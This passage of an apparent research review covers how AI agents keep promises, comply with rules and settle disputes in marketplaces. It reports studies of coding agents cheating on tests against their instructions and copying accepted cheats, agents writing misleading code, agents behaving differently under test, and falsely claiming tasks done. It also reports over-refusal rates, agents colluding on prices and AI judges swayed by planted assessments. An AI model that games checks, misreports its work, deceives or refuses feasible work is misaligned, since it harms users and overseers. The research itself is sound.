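The outcome is less obvious when this program meets a copy of itself, because each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. A proof of P would make P true, because the program cooperates when it finds one. The system can therefore prove P, and if the maximum proof length is large enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues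 (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer. They had to prove what the programs would do instead of running them, because searching for a proof takes impractically long.

All these programs respond to defection with defection, so Downs would count them as enforcement. Unlike ordinary retaliation, their response comes in the same round as the breach and therefore works even on an agent that will never meet its partner again.

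### Why a language model is hard to read

A language model is also a program, but a trading partner can learn very little from reading it. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which contain no readable rule for when the model will break a promise. Nobody has a practical way to prove that a large model will keep a particular agreement.

The weights also leave out much of what determines an agent's conduct. Two agents can run on the same model with opposite instructions, so a check for identical weights would not show that they will behave alike. To simulate the seller's agent properly, the buyer's agent would need that agent's instructions, memory and tools. The seller is unlikely to share these, because they may include the lowest price it would accept.

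A buyer could test the seller's agent without seeing inside it, but such tests have limits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program will do without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. An agent that can tell a test from a real sale meets this condition, since it can keep its promises in every test and break them afterwards.

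Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it is tied to behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received imperfect signals about which program they faced. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, full cooperation was possible if the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but not at 47%. The exact figures apply only to those eight programs. Programs that demanded certainty could sustain full cooperation only with complete transparency.

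Agents could avoid the problem by letting a short program make the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) contrast such programs, which people can inspect and test, with opaque neural weights. They gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

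Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its reader, though they did not earn much more than their opponents. A buyer's agent that reads code therefore has to allow for misleading code. It also needs assurance that the code it reads is the code that will run, which a marketplace could provide by running both programs itself. Even then, the agent can inspect only the steps that code carries out, such as releasing a payment, and not the physical work of a warehouse.

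Readable code also helps agents keep agreements they should not have made. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about collusion, for example between agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Two sellers' agents could use the same programs to fix prices.

### How cheating spreads when agents can see it

Transparency reassures agents if it shows them that others comply, but it may do the opposite if it shows them that others cheat. Vaid tested this with coding agents in November 2026. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating.

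Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted. The table's results come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
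| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Agents copied a cheat less often when a reviewer had rejected it, but they still cheated more than agents that had seen no cheat. In another experiment, where the labels did not come from a reviewer, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

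Vaid considers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the team tolerates cheating, which would explain why the label made such a difference to how many agents copied the same code. The record also gives them a method that works, which would explain why so many copied a cheat that had been rejected.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which Vaid had planted one that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Simmons found a similar pattern among governments that broke the IMF's rule, although she attributed it to reputation.

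The models differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The task made cheating unusually attractive because no honest program could pass. The agents that cheated broke a rule in their instructions rather than a promise to another agent, so nobody lost anything directly.

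Neither theory of compliance predicts this effect. Both treat transparency mainly as a restraint on the party being observed, but Vaid's agents changed their behaviour because of what they observed in others.

### How to publicise a breach

Reputation and exclusion work only if other agents hear about breaches, so a marketplace cannot keep every breach secret. Vaid's results are relevant to what the marketplace should publish and when.

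The timing of acceptance seems to matter a great deal. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. A marketplace could likewise list a sale as completed only after the buyer has tested the servers. Otherwise, other sellers' agents may see that slower machines earned full payment, and a later correction may not change what they learned from it.

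The form of the warning mattered too. Messages in the chat worked well if the cheat had no label, but an honest agent's note in the shared record explaining why it had stopped had almost no effect. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The effect of publicizing a penalty is harder to assess. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, agents were much more likely to follow a purchasing rule after hearing that another office had been fined. In Vaid's, agents that read about a penalty still cheated far more often than agents that had seen no cheat. One difference is that the purchasing agents already knew how to break the rule, by picking the cheaper vendor, while the coding agents also saw code that showed them how to cheat. If that explains the results, a marketplace can safely announce that it fined a seller for sending servers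 to a higher bidder, because every seller already knows how to do that. If a seller found a way to pass off slow machines as fast ones, the marketplace should publish the seller's name and the penalty but not the method. Nobody has tested this directly, and Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

A marketplace can also monitor closely without publishing much of what it finds. The IMF, for example, sends staff to member countries to report on their policies to its executive directors, who discuss and criticise them. When Dai was writing, the Fund usually did not make this information public.

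## Capacity building for promises that agents cannot keep

Publishing a breach does little good if the seller's agent had no way to keep its promise. Chayes and Chayes recommended technical and financial help, known as capacity building, for such cases.

An AI agent's capacity depends mostly on how its operator has configured it. To keep its promise of a progress report on Thursday, the seller's agent needs:

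- *tools*, such as access to the warehouse's stock system and a way to send the report
- *scheduling*, so that something starts the agent on Thursday
- *memory* that lasts until then
- *authority* over anyone else who has to act, or at least a way to give them the task
- *knowledge of its own limits*, so that it promises the report only if it has everything else.

An operator may be able to add a scheduler to every copy of an agent in an afternoon, whereas a government that lacks inspectors may need years to train them. Giving an agent knowledge of its own limits is harder because that knowledge depends partly on the model.

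### Promises that are empty from the start

Tang and colleagues call a promise an *empty commitment* if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out the promised action. (The runtime is the software that starts and stops the agent.) They distinguish three types of failure:

- In a *capability failure*, the agent has no tool for the action. For example, it promises to email a summary but cannot send email.
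- In a *temporal failure*, the action falls due when the agent is not running, and the agent cannot schedule anything. The Thursday report is an example.
- In an *agentive failure*, someone else has to act and the agent cannot give them the task. An agent might promise that a colleague will call back when it has no way to reach any colleague.

Agents also make promises that they could keep but take no steps to keep. An agent with a reminder tool might say that it will remind the user at nine but never call the tool. Tang and colleagues call this promise *unanchored*. The user misses the reminder whether the promise is empty or unanchored, but a new tool helps only if the promise is empty. An agent that makes unanchored promises needs to use the tools it already has.

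To measure these failures, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as requests to send a reminder, watch for an event or remember something for the next conversation. They tested four small open-weight models: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. The table shows how often the models' replies contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim that the task was already done. For these figures, the prompts described the available tools but not the runtime.

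| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and lasting memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It usually said it could not do the task or explained how the user could. The comparison with smaller models is not quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and used some reasoning while the smaller models used none. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that empty promises are mainly a problem of smaller models.

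The 45.9% figure also depends on the type of request. With no tools, the open-weight models failed on 26.2% of the requests from real voice commands and 51.7% of those the researchers wrote from templates. These two figures include a second version of the test, in which the model played a customer support agent. The automatic judge was also too strict, but the overall failure rate is still at least 31.5% if every reply that human annotators would have cleared counts as a success.

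Each added tool removed most of the failures it was meant to prevent. Without tools, 54.8% of the models' promises were temporal failures, compared with 0.2% with a scheduler. But 32.1% of promises were still capability failures, because the models kept promising to send emails or remember things. Even with the scheduler, they also left 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call unanchored.

This supports the managerial claim that supplying a missing tool prevents breaches, but it does not count against the enforcement theory, because the models gained nothing by failing.

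The creditor in these tests was a human user, so applying the results to agreements between agents is an inference. Agents that trade might make more empty promises than chat assistants, because most of their agreements concern later actions. Tang and colleagues estimate that chat assistants made only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies in 2023–24, when users rarely asked for anything to happen later. However, a buyer's agent could demand proof, such as the reference number of a scheduled task, while the users in these tests did not.

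The customer support version is the closest to trade, since a seller's agent also speaks for an organisation. Without tools, the support agent failed less often than the general assistant (30.6%), but 27.3% of its promises were agentive failures, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. It stopped making these promises once it could file tickets with a human team.

### Three ways to stop empty promises

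Tang and colleagues also tested three remedies that leave the agent's tools unchanged. The simplest adds a few facts about the runtime to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes. A *capability card* goes further by instructing the agent to call the scheduler now or make no promise. The last remedy is a checker that reads each finished reply. If it finds an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim, the same model rewrites the reply.

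Any of these could make an agent too cautious, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the agent declined.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Runtime facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Checker and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

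The facts nearly halved the failure rate when the agent had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler, because telling a model when it runs does not make it use the scheduler. The card removed most failures when the agent had no tools. When the agent had a scheduler, however, the card more than doubled over-refusal, as the models declined to set reminders they could have set.

Rewriting did best, but the results probably overstate its benefit because the same checker flagged the replies and scored the outcome. It would have missed the failures it tends to miss both times. The checker caught 92% of the failures that human annotators identified, but about three in ten of its flags were false alarms. Rewriting also takes the most work, since an operator has to check every reply and rewrite about 29% of them.

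All three remedies work mainly by making the agent promise less. Downs and colleagues might object that compliance then rises only because the promises are easier to keep. But a buyer loses little when an agent withdraws a promise it could never have kept, and a buyer who learns on Monday that no report will come has time to arrange something else. Over-refusal is the more serious loss, because the agent declines work it could have done.

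### What a penalty can do about inability

Fining an agent does not give it a capability it lacks, such as a scheduler. If the agent has no chance of keeping its promise, a larger fine only costs its principal more.

A fine may still deter careless promising. Suppose an agent earns $1 for each promise it keeps and pays a fine of F dollars for each one it breaks. If it puts its chance of success at p, it will promise when

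p > (1 − p)F.

An agent that earns $1 for each promise it keeps and is fined $1 for each one it breaks should promise only if it expects to succeed more than half the time. An overconfident agent needs a much larger fine to deter it. If its real chance of success is 50% but it believes the chance is 80%, it will keep promising until the fine exceeds $4. With a fine of $3, it still promises and loses an average of $1 each time.

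Language models seem to be overconfident in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half the tasks but overestimated its chances. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and made almost nothing.

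The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Every contract carried the same penalty, so the improvement came from experience of failure, and the experiment does not show how a larger penalty would have affected the models. The experiment also used models from 2025 and earlier, with reasoning switched off.

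A penalty may work better on the principal, which can change what the agent is able to do. If a scheduler costs the seller $600 a year and fines for missed reports cost $900, the seller will buy the scheduler, provided it finds out why its agent keeps failing. The penalty then builds the agent's capacity indirectly.

### Memory aids and ledgers

An agent that could keep a promise may still forget it. In Wei and colleagues' simulated offices, models failed to carry out between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, when they had no policy on cancellations to follow. (Some of these failures occurred because one type of request left out the text that the agent was supposed to post.)

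The researchers then asked five of the models to keep a ledger of their promises and update it when something changed. Keeping a ledger greatly reduced the opposite error, carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation. The rate of this error fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, and from 21% to 0% for GPT-6 Luna, but only from 32% to 24% for Llama.

A poorly designed record can do harm. When the researchers supplied a record that listed each promise and its creditor but omitted cancellations, Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%. The models also made errors in their own ledgers. Without a rule about who may cancel a promise, they often recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them.

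How the agent receives the record matters too. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a ten-step purchasing project in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An agent succeeded if it carried out every step it should have and no others.

| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
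|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each request | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instructions, and software that blocked wrong steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Showing the agent an accurate checklist helped much less than telling it what the checklist implied. Without reasoning, the larger model did better with an unverified ledger it wrote itself (70%) than with the accurate checklist (55%). Reasoning reduced the differences, so stronger models may need these aids less.

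Zhang and colleagues call the blocking software "enforcement", but it is not a sanction because it imposes no loss on anyone. It is closer to a safeguard that the operator installs for its own agent. It can stop the agent from ordering the same servers twice, but it cannot make the agent send a report it has forgotten. It also depends on identifying each request correctly. When another model reworded the requests, success with blocking fell from 100% to 78% in a smaller sample.

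Remembering to act at the right moment has proved harder. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) put eight models through a simulated week of errands, some due at a set time and others when something happened. An agent loses points for missing a task or acting at the wrong time. The models averaged 60.0 out of 100 without help, 62.8 with a to-do list, and 65.1 when they could switch on regular prompts to check for changes. When the prompts were always on, the score fell below 58 because the models acted too often when nothing was due. No method got the models to complete more than half of the tasks that carried over from one day to another.

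*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports better results with a memory system that stores each intention and checks for the cue to act on it. For a promise with a fixed date, such as the Thursday report, ordinary scheduling software is probably more reliable, because the agent does not have to keep track of the date.

### Shared formats and statements of ability

Two agents can each do their part and still fail if they understood the agreement differently. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), coding agents wrote separate parts of the same program. The parts worked together 58.2% of the time when the agents had a full specification and 24.6% when they had the least detailed one.

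The protocol in *AECP* replaces free-form messages between coding agents with structured records. An agent records what its part of the program will provide, and the software creates a placeholder that the agent's partners can build on. The software later compares the finished code with the record, rejects mismatches it can detect, and makes the partners read any revision. Teams using the protocol had an average test pass rate 28.2% higher than teams that sent free-form messages and 10.6% higher than a single agent, but used 46% more tokens than the single agent.

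The protocol also shares useful findings between agents, so the results cannot be attributed to the recorded promises alone. The agents were on one team, under software that could reject their work. Two companies would have to agree on who runs that software.

A shared format could also show a buyer what the seller's agent can do. Under Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an *agent card* that lists its skills. (This is different from Tang and colleagues' capability card, which instructs the agent itself.) *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that such a card does not show how reliable a skill is, so a reliable agent and one that exaggerates can publish the same card. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), digitally signing the card is optional. A signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered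 it, but not that the agent can do what the card lists.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that buyers that choose agents by the agents' own claims may reward exaggeration. It calls for contracts that set a budget and a deadline and require the agent to report failure explicitly. But some of the most important facts are easy to verify. A marketplace could check whether an agent has a scheduler, keeps memory between sessions and can file tasks with its company's staff, and add the results to the agent's card.

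### Who would pay for another party's capacity

Under the Montreal Protocol, other members supported funding for Russia's phase-out because they also benefited from it. In the server sale, the seller's company is the obvious party to pay for its agent's tools, but it may have little reason to do so if the buyers bear the losses when the agent fails.

Suppose again that the scheduler costs $600 a year, and that missed reports cost each of the seller's 20 regular buyers $50 a year. Together the buyers lose $1,000, so the scheduler is worth buying, but no single buyer would spend $600 to save $50. Each would prefer that another buyer paid for it, as with the cost of punishing a cheat. The marketplace could solve this by providing a scheduler and charging each buyer $30. If it offered the same service to every seller, the cost per buyer would probably be much lower.

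Sometimes the buyer can easily supply the missing capacity. Many agents that cannot start themselves do run when a message arrives. If the buyer's agent has a scheduler, it can message the seller's agent on Thursday, restate the order and ask for the report. The seller's agent then only has to promise to answer when asked, which it can do without a scheduler or lasting memory. But the seller's agent has to disclose its limitation in advance so that the buyer knows to send the message.

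Paying for a counterpart's tools can also reward neglect. A seller that expects buyers or the marketplace to provide a scheduler has less reason to buy one. Whoever provides the help can make it conditional on better performance, as the other members did with Russia. The threat to withdraw the help then works as a sanction.

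## Dispute processes for interpretation, release and adjudication

A seller whose agent has no scheduler and a seller who has sold the servers to another buyer may both blame a technical problem for the delay. Someone has to find out what happened before the buyer offers help or claims a penalty, and this is one function of a dispute process.

| Job | In the server sale | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
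| Fix what a term meant | Does "delivery by the tenth" mean shipped or arrived? | Managerial |
| Release or revise the promise | The warehouse floods and the seller asks for another week | Managerial |
| Decide whether there was a breach and whether to excuse it | The servers came late, and the seller blames the carrier | Either, since the finding can lead to help or to a penalty |
| Order a remedy | The seller replaces slow machines or forfeits its deposit | Managerial if it corrects the failure, a sanction if it imposes a loss for the breach |

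Excusing honest mistakes can reduce what large fines cost honest sellers. The marketplace in the server sale needed a fine of about $13,900 to deter a $5,000 breach, and a seller whose agent misread 2% of its deadlines paid an average of $278 per sale in fines. Suppose a panel excuses 90% of honest mistakes but also excuses a quarter of the cheats. The fine then has to rise to about $18,500 because fewer cheats pay it, but the honest seller's average cost falls to $37. If the panel excused half of each group, the honest seller's average cost would be $278 again, so excuses help only if the panel can tell honest mistakes from cheating.

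### Who may release an agent's promise

A buyer who no longer needs the servers can release the seller from its promise. The seller's agent has to know whether the person canceling the order has the right to do so.

Wei and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with six models and 1,440 scripted office chats. In a typical chat, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later the booking is called off by Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, her manager, another colleague or a bot. The message may be direct, a hint or a second-hand report. The assistant then receives an automatic notice that the agenda is final. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice or someone she has named may release the assistant from its promise, unless company policy gives someone else that right. The assistant should check a second-hand report with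 Alice.

Smaller models often carried out a promise after a valid cancellation, while larger models rarely did this but dropped promises when almost anyone directly told them to. When a colleague with no right to cancel told them to stop, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83%, mostly without asking Alice. Reasoning before answering made smaller models behave more like the larger ones. With reasoning, Gemma-4-12B carried out 9% of validly cancelled promises, down from 53%, but after an invalid cancellation its rate of dropping promises was 46 percentage points above its ordinary rate of forgetting, up from 11 points.

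Half of the chats included a company policy that only the requester or someone they name may cancel. With this policy, the larger models usually asked Alice before dropping anything. But the smaller models still carried out many cancelled promises, and GPT-6 Luna did so more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%).

Keeping a ledger stopped most models from carrying out cancelled promises, but the ledger did not specify who may cancel them. Without the policy, they recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of cases and then often acted on the record. The table shows the share of chats that each model handled entirely correctly.

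| Model | Neither | Policy | Ledger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 81% | not tested | not tested |

Adding a ledger to the policy helped all five models that had one, but only GPT-6 Luna improved by clearly more than chance would produce.

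Without the policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who told them to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. They did so in 67% to 100% of chats, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

The models gained nothing from these mistakes, and a rule and a record each reduced one kind of mistake, as the managerial theory would predict. In a sale, unlike in the chats, the seller's agent can gain from a mistake. If a second buyer offers more, the agent benefits from treating a stray remark by the first buyer's warehouse staff as a cancellation. A contract can guard against this by naming who may release the seller and requiring a signed message from them. The study also tested only cancellation, so it does not show how agents would handle a request for another week.

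### A late delivery from notice to appeal

Suppose a company orders servers for $6,000, and its agent asks for "delivery by the tenth". The seller's agent hands the servers to the carrier on the tenth, and they arrive on the fourteenth. The buyer's payment is in escrow. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for such disputes between US companies.

The buyer's agent can flag the problem, but only its company can file a claim. The flag lapses if the company doesn't act within 14 days. The company can also file without a flag, which helps if its agent has no reason to report a bad purchase. Filing costs 10% of the price, here $600, and the payment stays in escrow until the dispute ends. The fee may deter mistaken complaints by satisfied buyers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) includes such complaints in a simulated marketplace.

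Software can settle some claims by itself, such as claims that a signature was forged or that an agent exceeded its written authority. It could also have settled this one if the contract had required the carrier to scan the servers at the buyer's address by the tenth. But "delivery by the tenth" could mean either date, so the claim goes to arbitrators.

The order is worth more than $1,000, so human arbitrators, drawn at random from a published pool, decide the dispute. AI models would decide a smaller claim. Both sides submit evidence to a record in which each new entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed. The arbitrators then have 24 hours to rule.

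The arbitrators can release the payment to the seller, refund it or split it. Suppose they find both readings reasonable and return $900 to the buyer. If they treat this as a partial defeat, as Stone does in a similar example, the buyer forfeits half of its filing fee and ends up $600 better off. Either side can appeal within 48 hours by paying $900. Five arbitrators from another part of the pool then make a final ruling.

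The fee depends on the price of the order, not the size of the loss. A buyer who lost $200 because of the delay would have to risk $600 to recover it, so many small breaches would probably go unclaimed. The arbitrators also can't order replacement machines or set a new delivery date. Apart from the early flag, the protocol does little to help the parties carry out their agreement.

Software can confirm that authorised arbitrators signed a ruling, but not that the ruling was right. In Stone's example, a company's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, because the company did not name the state. The panel returns $175 to the company and gives the hotel $75, so the hotel bears most of the loss even though it supplied the room that the agent booked.

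The protocol is only a design, and Stone calls for a 90-day pilot before its general release.

### What the record must show and whom a ruling binds

*The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (2026), from the American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private arbitration, lists four things that a dispute over an agent's deal has to establish. These are who was behind an action, for whom they acted, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. For the late servers, the panel would need:

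- the exact terms, in a form that neither side can change afterwards
- each agent's spending limit and other authority at the time of the deal
- the messages about delivery, including any release or new date and who sent it
- the carrier's own record of when the servers left and arrived.

Several designs protect the terms with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), both agents sign the fingerprint before the buyer's fee goes into escrow. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes an open standard, published in June 2026, that attaches the fingerprint to the payment and lets the parties choose the governing law and a way to resolve disputes. The association stresses that the standard proves what the parties agreed to but does not make the agreement enforceable. A fingerprint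 also cannot show what the parties meant by a term such as "delivery".

A ruling can bind only people and organisations, since an agent is not a legal person. The association points out that US rules on electronic transactions already allow two electronic agents to form a contract without any person reviewing the terms. A company probably can't escape liability by blaming its agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. According to the paper, identifying the responsible company is harder, because current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

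An arbitrator's power also depends on consent. If the carrier never agreed to the process, a ruling between the buyer and the seller does not bind the carrier, and the seller may have to pursue it separately. Companies with no arbitration agreement can go to court. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* warns that courts will apply doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The warning is plausible, although the association has an interest in promoting arbitration.

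### Shared vocabularies, juries and mixed panels

Agents could avoid some disputes by using words in the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest agreements between organisations that define terms such as "delivery" and "place order" and include a clause on resolving disputes. Stone reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, turned on ambiguous specifications, which gives the managerial theory some support. But parties may settle clear cases before they reach a jury, so ambiguity probably explains a smaller share of all breaches.

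It is also hard to spot an ambiguous term in advance. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, and asked which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One market asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. The word "suit" probably seemed clear until he appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that only some traders considered a suit. A lawyer might have done better than the models, but shared definitions can settle only the questions their drafters foresee.

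Parties that can state their terms formally may not need an adjudicator. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a third party's software holds the payment until the seller's agent proves that it has completed the work, then releases the payment without the buyer's approval.

In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) designs a jury system on the Solana blockchain for claims that need judgment. In one example, a client and a freelance developer disagree over whether the developer delivered work worth $2,000. The system randomly selects three jurors, who each put down at least 1,000 units of collateral and vote in secret. Each juror in the majority earns about $7 plus a share of the 200 units of collateral that the dissenter loses. The dispute takes about four days and costs the filer $15. Each appeal enlarges the jury, from 3 to 7, then 15 and finally 31.

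A larger jury helps if its members are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 31 is right 99% of the time. But if a misleading document leaves each juror only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 31 only 13%. The rewards can also encourage jurors to vote for the answer they expect others to give, whether or not they believe it.

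Bribery is another risk, and Schuh advises against using the system for disputes worth more than it would cost to capture the jury. Holders of a token called UMA vote on Polymarket's disputes, and in March 2025 someone with about a quarter of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. Accord gives each juror one vote to make this harder, though a rich attacker can still buy more chances of being chosen as a juror.

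Other designs mix people and AI agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the agent that accepts a task posts a bond, and the party that assigned the task must match it to challenge the result. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes a hypothetical case in which adjudicators read an agent's log, find that the agent made no error and amend the rule with human approval. This is closer to managerial theory, because the dispute leads to a better rule. The Agentic Dispute Protocol, a 2025 draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, allows mediation, followed by a binding decision if mediation fails.

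| Proposal or service | Who or what decides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with shared terms (Reid and colleagues) | Whoever the dispute clause names | Framework only |
| ADRP (Stone) | Software, AI panels or human panels | Invented example, pilot still to come |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | Software that checks a proof | Mathematical guarantee for one agent under one contract |
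| Accord (Schuh) | Random jurors with collateral | Invented example |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Software, then people or AI agents | Design only |
| Adjudication with rule changes (Ruan) | A separate adjudicating body | Invented example |
| Agentic Dispute Protocol (IETF) | A mediator or a binding decision-maker | Design only |
| Kleros | Random jurors with collateral | More than 1,000 disputes since 2019 |
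| UMA | A vote weighted by token holdings | Real disputes, including the $7 million market |

Kleros and UMA show that people will use dispute services when real money is at stake, but neither is a test of disputes between AI agents.

### What arbitration bodies offer

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* took effect on 18 February 2026. An AI model summarises each side's case, both sides comment on the summaries, and the model drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The parties can agree to pause the arbitration for up to 30 days and try mediation. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and arithmetic errors.

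The association expects its AI arbitrator to cut a typical case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. But a case would take at least nine weeks if both sides used all the time the rules allow. Filing a claim costs $2,500, more than 40% of the price of the late servers. At that price and speed, the service would suit only the largest disputes between agents.

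The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and the association trained the model on its own construction awards (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). The tool had not produced an award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. JAMS (2024), a competing arbitration body, has published a contract clause and rules for disputes that involve AI.

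### How well AI models judge disputes

Wen and colleagues also tested language models as judges. They took 259 disputed Polymarket markets, asked five models to search the web and rule on each market three times, and compared each model's majority answer with the final outcome on UMA. The models agreed with UMA in 71% to 90% of cases. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

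Agreement with UMA is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since large token holders can swing its votes. The models were told to use only information from before each vote, but a web search may have returned later pages. The study also doesn't report how often a judge would have matched UMA by always giving the most common answer.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when an AI model judged the same item repeatedly, its verdicts were consistent 86% of the time. In an earlier study it cites, people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The AI judges also favoured whichever answer came first, and different models often disagreed. Taking the majority of repeated judgments smooths out random changes but can leave biases such as favouring the first answer in place. Five copies of one model share many of the same mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for five independent jurors.

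A judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of job applications in which models showed this bias at rates of 67% to 82%, regardless of the application's quality. If the same holds for legal arguments, a seller could gain an advantage by having the judge's model write its case.

Checking the facts does not fully protect an AI judge from manipulation. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly and gave it a score of 0.99. When the judge read a false "expert" assessment first, it still confirmed the 200 rows but failed the agent with a score of 0.70. A party to a dispute could submit such an assessment as evidence. A human arbitrator who reviews the AI's draft might catch the mistake, or might trust the draft too much.

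*Law in Silico* (2025) comes closest to a dispute between agents. In its simulated society, agents sue each other, and a language model gives the verdict and calculates compensation and penalties. Because the model is part of the simulation, its verdicts are little evidence of how accurately it would judge a real contract.

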